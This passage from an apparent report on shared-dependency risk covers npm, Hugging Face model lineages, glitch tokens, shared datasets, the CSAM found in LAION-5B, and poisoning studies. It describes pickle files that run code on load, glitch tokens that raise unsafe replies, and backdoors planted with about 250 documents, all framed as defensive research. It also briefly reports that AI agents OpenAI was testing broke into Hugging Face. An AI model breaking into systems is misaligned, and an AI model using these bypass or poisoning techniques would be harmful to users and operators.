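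The study also reports that an average package reached about 230 others. By its definitions, this figure should equal the average number of trusted packages, given as 80, because each link between two packages counts once toward each average. The two figures therefore can't both describe the same graph. The discrepancy doesn't affect the figures for the top five packages.

Control over packages was even more concentrated. In 2015, 59 maintainers each reached more than 10,000 packages, and by 2018, 391 did. To estimate what a group of maintainers could do together, the researchers started with the one who had the greatest reach, then repeatedly added whoever reached the most packages not already counted. The first 20 maintainers together reached more than half of npm. Finding the group of 20 with the greatest reach is too hard to compute at this scale, so another group might reach even more.

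Reach measures how far a flaw could spread, which can be very different from the harm it does. The sabotaged package event-stream had a reach of 5,466, but its hidden code stole only from users of one wallet app. Another 1,165 packages had at least as much reach.

Defenders can use the same concentration. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the number of unvetted maintainers an average package relies on. Vetting the code of the top 300 packages would similarly halve the number of unvetted packages. Vetting code is more work because reviewers would have to keep up with new releases. One new release from each of the top 400 packages would give them more than 100,000 changed lines to read.

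Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, measured the concentration of known vulnerabilities in a random sample of 1,077,946 packages, about a quarter of the npm registry in September 2023. They listed every direct and transitive dependency of each package's default or latest stable version and looked up the exact versions in vulnerability databases. They found at least one known vulnerability in the dependency networks of 232,836 packages, or 21.6 percent.

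Of the 1,515 vulnerabilities in the database, the 7 most frequent made up a quarter of all cases of this exposure and the 23 most frequent made up half. Fixing those 23 everywhere would remove half the cases, but many packages would still have another vulnerability. On average, a fix arrived 4 years and 11 months after the first vulnerable version.

Zimmermann and colleagues had found that up to 40 percent of npm packages relied on code with a known vulnerability. The drop to 21.6 percent doesn't show that npm became safer, because the two studies used different methods. Zimmermann and colleagues linked package names without checking which version each package would install, and they counted only vulnerabilities that had no fix yet. Robinson and colleagues checked versions and also counted vulnerabilities that had fixes.

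### Registries compared

JavaScript has a reputation for long lists of tiny packages. Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate it with two tools for building websites: the JavaScript framework Express brought in 47 transitive dependencies, while the core of Spring, a Java framework, brought in ten. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, argues that the reputation is misleading. He examined 50 popular projects in each of ten registries and calculated an amplification factor for every project:

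amplification = transitive dependencies ÷ direct dependencies

For a project with no direct dependencies, he divided by 1. The average ratio was 24.7 for Maven Central, the main Java registry, and 4.3 for npm. It was 1.5 for Python's PyPI, just under 1 for Rust's crates.io, and 0.3 for CocoaPods, which serves Apple developers. Arafat concludes that companies using Java need to audit their transitive dependencies more systematically.

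The Maven projects averaged 80.3 dependencies in total (5.4 direct and 74.9 transitive), and the npm projects averaged 83.7 (30.9 direct and 52.8 transitive). A typical user therefore had to trust about as many packages in either registry, and much of the difference in ratio comes from how many of them developers list themselves.

Arafat also counted npm packages that developers need only to write and test a program. Zimmermann and colleagues normally left these out because npm does not install them along with a package. For Maven, Arafat counted only the dependencies needed to compile and run a program. This difference raises npm's count of direct dependencies and probably lowers its ratio. A few extreme projects, including one with an amplification of 198.5, pull up the Maven average, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 11.8 to 40.9. The study still gives good reason to worry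 about Java's hidden dependencies, but it doesn't justify worrying less about npm.

Studies of whole registries are better for finding the most important libraries. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (2025) maps more than 1.3 million Java components and 20.9 million dependency links. It examines how far failures would spread if the most central components disappeared, as the npm package left-pad did in 2016.

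*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026), a study of PyPI, recommends judging a package's importance across the whole registry rather than by its own popularity. It suggests PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages, as a starting point. Each package passes its score to the packages it depends on, so a library scores highly if important packages depend on it. In the bicycle example, the decoding library would again rank first.

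But PageRank does not measure whether anyone is maintaining a package, as the study points out. xz would have had the same score whether Lasse Collin had three helpers or none, and its score would not have changed when he handed the releases to Jia Tan. The OpenSSF Criticality Score, another ranking of important projects, includes recent activity and community size. Jia Tan's frequent contributions could have made xz look healthier by both measures.

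Registry data also don't show which libraries companies have built into the programs they run. The Linux Foundation (2022) and Harvard's Lab for Innovation Science tried to fill this gap with Census II, which identifies more than a thousand of the most widely deployed open-source application libraries. Such a list helps donors and auditors decide where to start, but measuring concentration would also require each library's share of use.

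### Family trees of open models

A base model's direct dependents are the models fine-tuned from it. Its reach also includes models fine-tuned from those, and so on.

Ma and colleagues used a snapshot of Hugging Face from July 18, 2025. They began with 2,975 models listed as used by applications on the site. A program then followed the information on the models' pages to the models they came from and the models that came from them, adding 106,236 for a total of 109,211. The researchers traced 98,436 of these, or 90.1 percent, to 161 base models, each with more than 100 models in its tree. Twenty-six of those base models had trees of more than 1,000.

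The 90.1 percent figure is compatible with very different degrees of concentration. If each model belongs to one family, the largest family could have just over 1,000 members, about 1 percent of the total. But the other 160 families could also be as small as these figures allow, which would leave the largest with

98,436 − (25 × 1,001) − (135 × 101) = 59,776 models

or 55 percent of the total. In the first case, the Herfindahl index would be about 0.005, as if there were some 180 equal families. In the second, it would be about 0.30, as if there were three. A flaw in the largest base model might therefore affect one open model in a hundred or more than half of them. Ma and colleagues mention LLaMA, BERT and Mistral as central families, but the 90.1 percent figure gives no indication of their sizes. The snapshot also predates the models of 2026.

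The researchers' sampling method probably also raised the percentage. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, according to Nguyen and colleagues, so the sample covers roughly 5 percent of them. If an application used one member of a big family, the program could find the rest by following the links, but it could find a model with no relatives only if an application used that model. A random sample of the site could give a much lower share.

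Direct use was far less concentrated than ancestry. Of the 2,975 models, 2,059 (69 percent) appeared in only one application each. The most popular model, the image generator FLUX.1-dev, appeared in 64 applications, about 3 percent of those that named their models. Of the models that applications used, 42.8 percent were fine-tuned versions of others. As with the decoding library, a list of the models that products use directly would miss most of what they have in common.

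Most family trees were shallow, with at most two generations of fine-tuning. The longest chain had 40 steps and began with Command R, a language model from Cohere. Chains that began with two older language models, GPT-2 and the small version of T5, had more than 15 steps. The software libraries behind the same applications usually had longer chains, and 47 percent of them had a depth of 7.

A model can affect many others even when the chain of derived models is short. A base model with 1,000 direct fine-tuned versions has a depth of 1, and a flaw in its weights would have to persist through only one round of further training to appear in all of them.

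### Software flaws inside model files

The 16,977 flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues tracked came from a database maintained by the security company Protect AI. Developers had mentioned 22.1 percent of them in at least one open-source project, but only 136, or 0.8 percent, had served as the base for another model. Those 136 had 419 fine-tuned descendants. The flagged models had thus spread mainly because developers used them directly.

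The descendants were unevenly distributed too, with four models accounting for 49 percent of them. The image-recognition model YOLO11 had 100, and the other three had 50, 32 and 24.

Many of the flags concern an ordinary software flaw in how someone saved the model, not what the model had learned. Developers store a trained model's weights in a file, and for a long time the usual format for this in Python was pickle. Python loads a pickle file by following instructions inside it, and those instructions can run other code. An attacker can therefore add a command that steals passwords, and it will run as soon as somebody loads the model, even if they never ask it anything.

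The researchers looked more closely at code that used 289 of the flagged models. Protect AI had flagged 237 of these for unsafe loading and 59 for unsafe operations while the model runs, with a few flagged for both. None was flagged for a backdoor in the model's design. So the immediate danger from these models lies mostly in the software around the weights.

A developer can avoid the problem by saving the weights in a format such as Safetensors, which holds no executable code, or by using a setting that makes the loading program refuse anything except weights. Nguyen and colleagues found 533 places where code loaded a flagged model in an unsafe way. In 272, the developer had called a function with no such protection. In the other 261, the function offered protection, but the developer had left out the setting or turned it off. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check of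 where the model came from or whether somebody had changed it.

Developers who fine-tune a flagged model often keep its unsafe format. One flagged text classifier had 24 descendants, and only four had moved to Safetensors. Across all the flagged models, 43 of the 419 descendants had flags of their own. More may be unsafe, since the scanner had not checked most of the text classifier's descendants and may have missed other unsafe models.

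The 22.1 percent figure is also only a rough guide to danger, because a project can mention a model without loading it. The most frequently mentioned flagged model, with 976 mentions in 350 projects, was a tiny one that Hugging Face had made for automated tests. The flags come from a scanner that can make mistakes and doesn't look for poisoned training data. On the other hand, the search covered only public code on GitHub, so it could not count companies that load the same files in private.

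### Models missing from the counts

Both studies rely on uploaders to declare which model they started from. If a developer fine-tunes a popular model without saying so, her version looks like the start of a new family unless somebody infers its real parent. Such omissions make the collection appear more diverse than it is, which counteracts the bias in how Ma and colleagues chose their sample. We can't tell from the declared links which effect is larger.

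Private models do not appear in the family trees on Hugging Face. A firm that sells assistants to bicycle shops may download an open model, fine-tune it on its customers' questions and keep the result on its own servers. If a hundred firms did this with the same base model, its family tree would not change.

Download figures do not solve this problem. The flagged text classifier had more than 655,000 downloads, but automated systems may account for many of them, as with Log4j. Conversely, a firm may download a model once and use it to answer millions of questions.

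A count of open models also misses models that companies offer only through an online interface, because customers never receive the weights. Thousands of products could depend on one such model without appearing in the count. Of the 3,859 applications that Ma and colleagues collected, 1,851 named no model. Some may have used an online model, and others may have left the information out.

Family trees also leave out Hugging Face, the site that distributes the models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into it.

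## Faulty vocabulary entries shared through reused tokenizers

GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, and Phi-2, a Microsoft model from 2023, both use the tokenizer that OpenAI made for GPT-2. Neither model started from the other's weights, but both fail when asked to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". Researchers use the term "glitch token" for a vocabulary entry that makes a model misread or mishandle its input. This usually happens because the model rarely or never saw the token during training.

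### How a useless entry gets into a vocabulary

The developers of most language models build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters, or the bytes that encode them. It then repeatedly finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

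Suppose the sample contains only the word "cog", five times, and the username "cogzx", four times. If two pairs are equally common, the method takes the one further left. It then makes these merges:

| Step | Pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c + o | 9 | co |
| 2 | co + g | 9 | cog |
| 3 | cog + z | 4 | cogz |
| 4 | cogz + x | 4 | cogzx |

The vocabulary now has nine entries, made up of the five letters and the four new tokens. When the tokenizer reads new text, it applies the same merges in the same order, so "cogzx" becomes a single token.

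Developers usually run byte-pair encoding on a smaller dataset than the one they train the model on, and the two can contain different text. If they leave this user's posts out of the model's training text, the token cogzx never appears in it. The token cogz would not appear even if they kept the posts, because the tokenizer creates it only as a step towards cogzx. GPT-2's vocabulary contains a real intermediate token like this, "TheNitrome", which is part of the username "TheNitromeFan".

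A model processes each token as an embedding, a list of numbers, rather than as letters. The embedding starts out random and becomes useful as training adjusts it. If a token never appears in training, its embedding contains no information about the text the token stands for.

A single document can put an entry into a vocabulary. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched the published tokenizer data of StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, and traced several entries about Swiss German dialects to one file of solutions to a Wordle game. They also found odd entries for the English flag in Command R, a model from their own company, Cohere. These came from an open-source program that extracted text from Wikipedia and converted pictures of flags into emojis. Other developers may have used the same program, so an ordinary software dependency could have put the same useless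 entries into several vocabularies. Land and Bartolo submitted a fix, which the program's maintainers released.

### The discovery of "SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) grouped the tokens of GPT models by similarity of their embeddings and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each group. They expected a typical member of the group, but the same few strings kept appearing, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". A web search explained little, so they asked ChatGPT. When they told it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

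They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 entries in the vocabulary, and gave the few thousand suspect entries to ChatGPT in lists of 50. This left 374 problem tokens, which they divided into about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused" ones. Many of the merely confused tokens were fragments of common words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". The truly weird tokens made the models stall, produce unrelated words or, in GPT-3's case, insult the user. By February 14, OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT, but GPT-3 still behaved strangely.

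Commenters on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit community whose members count upwards one number at a time. Its most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments containing only a number. One commenter suggested that OpenAI had included these comments when it built the tokenizer but filtered them out before training the model. This would explain the usernames among the strings, but it was a guess about data the commenters had not seen. Another commenter linked other strings to the web pages of a video game, a conservation charity and a bridal shop.

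### Finding suspects from the weights

Rumbelow and Watkins had to prompt a model about every vocabulary entry, but Land and Bartolo narrowed the search for faulty entries by examining the model's weights first, using one of two indicators.

Many models have separate embeddings for the tokens they read and the tokens they write. For these models, Land and Bartolo measured the size of each input embedding, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Developers often train with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. If a token never appears in the training data, nothing counteracts the shrinking, and its embedding ends up close to zero.

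Other models, including GPT-2, use the same embeddings for reading and writing. During training, such a model learns to make wrong next tokens less likely. An unused token is always wrong, so training pushes the embeddings of all unused tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo took some entries they knew to be unused, such as bytes that never occur in standard text, and averaged their embeddings to get a reference, u. For the embedding e of every other token, they calculated

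distance = 1 − (e · u) ÷ (‖e‖ × ‖u‖)

Here e · u is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖e‖ and ‖u‖ are the magnitudes of e and u. The distance is 0 if e and u point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles, so a vocabulary entry with a small distance is suspected of being faulty.

Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2 percent of entries, leaving out those they could not put into a prompt. They used three prompts that strongly encourage a model to repeat a token, for example by showing it many identical inputs and outputs. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent for all three prompts.

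The researchers could check the method on OLMo, an open model, because they knew how often each token appeared in its training data. The size of an embedding closely tracked the token's frequency. Testing all 49,575 usable entries confirmed 191 glitch tokens, and testing only the 993 most suspicious entries confirmed 175. The shorter test missed 16, or about 8 percent. The strict threshold also leaves out tokens that cause trouble only in some prompts.

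### One vocabulary, several outcomes

Land and Bartolo's results include two vocabularies that developers of separate models reused:

| Vocabulary | Model | Entries tested | Glitch tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 993 | 178 |

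(The figure of 178 for OLMo differs from the 175 above, apparently because Land and Bartolo ranked the suspects with a slightly different measure.)

GPT-J had about three times as many confirmed glitch tokens as GPT-2 XL, and OLMo had almost 18 times as many as GPT-NeoX, though each pair shares a vocabulary. The best explanation is the difference in training text. The GPT-NeoX vocabulary was built from the Pile, the same dataset the model was trained on, so nearly every entry appeared in its training text. OLMo's developers used that vocabulary but trained on a different dataset. Among all the models they tested, Land and Bartolo found some of the highest counts in those whose developers had taken a large vocabulary from elsewhere and trained on their own text.

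A shared tokenizer therefore makes the same flaw possible in every model that uses it, but whether the flaw appears depends on each model's training. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. A developer who ran this test on GPT-2 before reusing its tokenizer would have had no warning about that entry.

Factors other than the choice of text probably matter too. Google's Gemma models share a vocabulary, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 glitch tokens in the smaller model and 800 in the larger. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) also found differences among three models with the same vocabulary. After showing each model a few examples of repetition, they asked it to repeat 85 strange tokens. GPT-2 XL repeated 43, the small GPT-2 18, and GPT-J 17. GPT-J is much larger than GPT-2 XL and repeated all of 100 ordinary English words,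 so neither size nor general ability explains its low score.

### The vocabulary behind "ForCanBeConverted"

Land and Bartolo found the entry "_ForCanBeConverted", where the underscore stands for a space, among the confirmed glitch tokens of Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Stability AI's StableLM2. All three companies had built their vocabularies from cl100k, which OpenAI published and used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Stability AI changed it slightly, Meta added 28,000 entries, and Alibaba extended it from about 100,000 entries to more than 150,000.

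Some of the additions were also faulty. Llama 3's included the entry "krvldkf", and Qwen's included valid Korean characters that never occur in normal text. A developer who extends a borrowed vocabulary can therefore add new glitch tokens to the inherited ones.

The shared vocabulary also let Land and Bartolo test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights are private. They took likely glitch tokens from the open models, presented them to OpenAI's models as a list of passwords, and asked for the list to be reformatted without changing the passwords. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the strings. Some changed a string and then failed to distinguish the altered version from the original. Replacing the vocabulary removes the old glitch tokens but can introduce new ones. GPT-4o has a different vocabulary from GPT-4, and some of its glitch tokens apparently come from Chinese advertisements.

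The same test can give evidence of where a model came from. A leak had suggested that Mistral, a French AI company, based its private "medium" model on Meta's Llama 2. Land and Bartolo found that the model could not repeat strings that Llama 2 models typically fail on. This supports the claim but does not prove it, since a separately trained model with the same tokenizer might also fail on those strings.

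Further training does not reliably remove such flaws. The Japanese company Rakuten added Japanese entries to the vocabulary of an open Mistral model and trained it further. The resulting model still failed on "_febbra", a fragment of the Italian word for February that is also a glitch token in Mistral's own models.

### How much the failures overlap

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, measured how many glitch tokens related models have in common. They asked each of seven models to repeat every entry in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. They classed an entry as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks.

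The chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights shared 1,070 glitch tokens, which Li and colleagues report as a similarity of 33.56 percent. The similarity was 41.76 percent between the larger of these models and Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama, and 65.04 percent between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

These percentages show that many failures are specific to one model, but the overlap is still much larger than chance would produce. If the 33.56 percent means the shared tokens as a share of all tokens that either Llama 2 model failed on, the models failed on an average of about 2,130 of the 32,000 entries. If their failures were unrelated, the number of shared glitch tokens would be at most about

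2,130 × 2,130 ÷ 32,000 ≈ 142

The observed 1,070 is about 7.5 times the expected number. Bommasani and colleagues made the same comparison of observed and expected joint failures for systems that judge the same people. The vocabulary probably doesn't explain all the excess, because the two models also have similar training data, and some strings are hard for any model to spell or count.

### A wider test in 2026

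Newer models still have glitch tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 22,026 of its 128,256 entries (17.17 percent), and Qwen3.8-27B failed on 29,451 of 248,320 (11.86 percent). Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 glitch tokens in Llama 3 8B.

The higher counts don't show that the problem has grown. Tang and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, asked the models to repeat, spell and count, and classed an entry as a glitch token if the model got any one task wrong. Land and Bartolo tested only the most suspicious 2 percent of entries and counted a token only if the model was almost incapable of repeating it. In the 2026 study, about a quarter of Llama's glitch tokens failed only the counting task. If repetition is the only task, the rates fall to 9.1 percent for Llama and 6.8 percent for Qwen. Even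 these rates cover all entries and use a looser definition of failure, so they aren't comparable with the 2024 results.

The wider test also partly measures general ability. The larger Llama 3.1 model, with 70 billion weights, has the same vocabulary as the small one but failed on about 28 percent fewer entries (15,878).

The evidence for the leading commercial models is weaker. Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they tested neither. For GPT-6, they cite a bug report about endless repetition that a user posted on OpenAI's developer forum. For Claude Opus 5, they cite a post on the forum LessWrong. Models can get stuck repeating themselves for other reasons, so a report of repetition does not establish that a vocabulary entry caused it.

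### Why deleting a bad entry harms good ones

Tang and colleagues tried to repair glitch tokens by deleting the merges that create them, so that the tokenizer would split the strings into shorter, better-trained tokens. They found that this did more harm than good.

One of Qwen's glitch tokens is "rastructure". The tokenizer uses it to build "Infrastructure", a normal token that the model handles well. Without the merge for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model fails the test on this common word. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the merges for all glitch tokens repaired about 8,100 entries but broke about 10,300, raising the share of failing entries from 17.17 to 18.91 percent.

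GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens after the tokenizer has processed the text as usual, so the merges stay unchanged. It looks up each glitch token in a table prepared in advance and substitutes a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text. To make the table, the program finds sequences of normal tokens that spell each glitch token's text, ranks them by how reliably the model handles their parts, and tests up to eight of the best on the model. "Infrastructure" remains a single token because the program never replaces normal tokens.

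Across the ten models, this method repaired an average of 85.10 percent of glitch tokens and reduced the average failure rate from 14.88 to 2.27 percent. Three earlier methods, which change the model's weights or internal calculations, repaired between 24.63 and 70.73 percent in the same tests. The method cannot repair about 5 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens because they have no usable replacement, mostly because they are already very short.

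The table works only for a particular tokenizer and set of weights, so anyone who fine-tunes the model has to make a new table. Making one took between about 20 minutes and two hours on eight powerful graphics processors. If a hundred companies had fine-tuned the same base model, each would need to make its own table, whereas they could all install the same repaired software library.

### Garbled answers, broken tools and unsafe replies

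Most of the demonstrated harm is wrong answers. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model asked about "fort awesome" correctly describes a library of website icons. When asked about "fortawesome", which is a glitch token, the model describes a game about building forts.

Tang and colleagues also tested 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models on more realistic tasks. The models had to answer a question about something with the token in its name, copy a sentence containing the token, and complete code that used it. They failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7 percent of the tokens. GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2 to 67.8 percent, so about a third of the answers were still wrong.

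Copying errors could matter most when a model controls other software. Suppose the bicycle shop's assistant has to enter a part's name in an order form, and the name is a glitch token. The assistant might enter a different name, and the shop would receive the wrong part or none at all. A customer would probably notice a garbled reply, but an ordering system might accept the wrong name.

Such cases seem to be uncommon in ordinary use. On four standard tests of general ability, only 1.9 percent of the questions contained a glitch token. GlitchPatch replaced tokens in 489 cases and changed whether the answer was correct in seven of them. Li and colleagues report that glitch tokens make up more than 2 percent of the text in three popular datasets of instructions and chats, but they count "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", because Vicuna misspelled it. A model that cannot spell "doesn" with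 hyphens may still understand "doesn't".

The evidence about security is more limited. Land and Bartolo warn that attackers could use glitch tokens to get around a model's safety rules. Tang and colleagues tested this by putting glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models. On average, 23.4 percent of the replies were unsafe, and GlitchPatch reduced this to 6.1 percent. The requests had the same text both times and only the tokens differed, which is good evidence that the glitch tokens caused many of the unsafe replies. But another AI model judged which replies were unsafe, and all three models had public weights, which make glitch tokens easier to find. Neither study reports an attacker using glitch tokens outside a test.

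## Flaws that enter through shared training data

Glitch tokens depend on a model's training text as well as its vocabulary, and developers often train on the same text too. A public dataset may contain wrong answers, illegal photographs or hidden triggers.

### How one dataset reaches many models

Some developers use the same dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of English Wikipedia, which supplied over 75 percent of the words in BERT's training data, 1.5 percent of the Pile and all of WikiText. Developers download a snapshot of the encyclopedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on the live site within minutes, but any vandalism present when a page is copied stays in the snapshot permanently.

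Other developers use a filtered copy of a large dataset. Nearly all the images in two smaller datasets, LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset, come from LAION-2B-en, an index of about 2.3 billion web images with English captions. A filter removes only the flaws its designers chose to look for, so others pass into the smaller dataset. Carlini and colleagues found that people downloaded the billion-image datasets less often than smaller recent ones, because they rarely needed the whole collection. Download counts therefore understate a large dataset's reach, much as the number of direct dependents understated the decoding library's.

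Developers also build new datasets out of old ones, especially for post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), most new open post-training datasets are reworked versions of existing ones. Their makers rephrase old questions, merge collections, or have a teacher model write new answers, which can contain the teacher's own errors.

*Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) mapped these relationships, starting with 83 popular datasets. The researchers had language models read the documentation, papers and blog posts about each dataset to find out what its makers had used, then traced the sources of those sources. This gave them 430 datasets and 971 links. Language models can invent links, so the researchers reviewed the doubtful ones by hand. Ma and colleagues had found far fewer links in a larger collection. The two samples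 are too different to compare directly, but much of the missing information apparently exists, scattered across papers and web pages.

Mathematics datasets had the longest ancestry, with an average depth of 2.92, compared with 1.05 for general datasets. One collection of mathematics problems, hendrycks_math, contributed directly to 19 other datasets.

The same source can also enter a dataset twice. Suppose the firm behind the bicycle shop's assistant fine-tunes it on two public collections of questions and answers, and both include a third collection that gives the wrong size for a brake pad. The assistant is then trained on the same mistake twice. In the open-instruct-v1 dataset, exact repeats of this kind made up 46.48 percent of the entries.

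### Random errors and leaked test questions

Carlini and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tolerate a lot of random error in their training data, such as a few wrong labels. But an attacker can teach a model one particular mistake with a tiny number of chosen examples, because they all reinforce that mistake.

Developers measure a model's ability with benchmarks, which are sets of questions it should not have seen before. If those questions leak into the training data, the model may remember the answers, and its score will then overstate what it can do. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) identifies several training datasets that directly include questions from the benchmarks Omni-Math and HARP.

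Benchmark questions can also leak into a dataset from the older datasets used to build it. Li, Shang and colleagues found benchmark questions in 19 datasets. One of them, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95 percent of Omni-Math, although the dataset's makers had never added that benchmark themselves. The questions came with the older datasets they had used. A company that compares ten models trained on such data could see good scores from all of them and mistake these for independent evidence of ability.

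### The unlawful images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion links to web images, each with a caption. Much of the data came from Common Crawl, a repository of web pages, and LAION used filters meant to remove illegal content. According to 404 Media, public chats show that LAION's leaders knew their datasets might contain images of child sexual abuse.

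In December 2023, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION's index of training images included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He compared digital fingerprints of the images, called hashes, with those of known abuse images. He also searched for similar pictures missing from the lists of known images, and outside organizations verified many of these. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children*, put the total at more than 3,200 suspected images. According to LAION (2024), Stanford had validated 1,008 links, or 0.000017 percent of the index.

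Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on parts of LAION-5B. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* also names Midjourney as a user of LAION's database. Google built its generator Imagen with a LAION dataset but decided in 2022 not to release it, after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data. OpenAI said it did not use LAION. Many other image generators derived from LAION's data in some way, but outsiders could not always tell which.

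The effect of the unlawful images on these models is hard to measure. Stanford's researchers thought the images probably made it easier to generate abuse images. But a model can also generate them by combining what it has learned from adult pornography and from harmless photos of children. Partnership on AI (2024) lists both the unlawful images and this combination as reasons why Stable Diffusion 1.5 was especially risky. Removing every unlawful image before training might therefore not have made the model safe.

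LAION withdrew its datasets on December 19, the day before Stanford published the report, and urged users to delete or clean their copies. LAION complained that it had heard about the findings from journalists, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months.

On August 30, 2024, LAION released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. It had compared its images with 16.2 million hashes from child protection organizations and a smaller set from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links. LAION could make this comparison because it had computed hashes of its own images in early 2023 as a defence against tampering, which Carlini and colleagues had warned about.

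LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and cites it to reject claims of many thousands. But the bound covers only images that the organizations already knew about, because an unrecorded abuse image has no hash to match. As a precaution against such images, LAION also removed about 65 million entries that an automatic classifier and a keyword filter both marked as suspicious. In a stricter version, it removed about 176 million.

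The cleaning also covered ordinary private photos of children. Human Rights Watch (2024) had found photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION's dataset, and LAION removed the links the group sent.

Cleaning LAION's official index left existing copies unchanged. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central authority hosts the data. LAION's solution was to let owners of derived datasets compare them with Re-LAION-5B and delete any entries missing from the new version. Tens of millions of entries are missing, so the comparison does not reveal which few led to illegal pictures, whereas a software patch usually reveals more about the flaw it repairs.

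None of this changed the models that developers had already trained. Each image had slightly adjusted the weights during training, and deleting its link afterwards did not reverse the adjustment. A developer could train a new model on cleaner data, and Stability AI said it now filtered unsafe content before training, but the old weights still worked. "We can't take that back," said Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, referring to the older model, which many people already had on their own computers.

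Thiel wanted websites to stop distributing the older models. Version 1.5 remained on Hugging Face for another eight months, until the company Runway removed it in August 2024 and called this a planned retirement. The removal stopped new downloads from that page but did not affect existing copies or models that people had fine-tuned from them. That November, Partnership on AI still described models built on version 1.5 as the most popular in criminal communities for generating abuse images.

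### How few planted documents are enough

Earlier studies of poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data, had mostly assumed that an attacker could get the examples into a dataset. Carlini and colleagues tested that assumption. LAION's datasets consist of links, and the image behind a link can change after LAION has checked it. The researchers calculated that anyone with $60 could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, because some of the web addresses had expired.

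Far fewer images might have been enough. The researchers simulated an attack by altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent, in their own copy of the data, and a model trained on it misclassified a chosen picture in 60 percent of cases. They did not tamper with any public data. Six of the ten datasets they examined later adopted the integrity checks they recommended, which compare an image's current hash with the original one. These checks can detect an image that has changed but not one that was harmful from the start, just as a valid signature could not show that Jia Tan's xz releases were safe.

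Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents an attacker must plant stays nearly constant, even as models and their training data grow. Researchers had usually described poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models seem safer because they are trained on more data and an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same percentage. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the data to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. This behaviour was harmless, and the researchers could measure it during pretraining.

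With 100 documents, the attack did not succeed. With 250, it worked at every model size. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the planted share

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 percent

The share was 0.0035 percent for the smallest model, more than 20 times as large, but the attack succeeded on both. The same pattern appeared when the team planted examples in fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

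A public dataset may therefore not become safer as it grows. Anthropic cautions that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also thinks an attacker's main difficulty is getting the documents into the training data. Two developers who use the same public dataset may filter it differently, and one of them could remove the planted documents without noticing them.

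### Whether later training removes a planted flaw

After pretraining, a model usually goes through several stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers, and in preference training, it learns to favour the better of two. Developers may then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing tasks.

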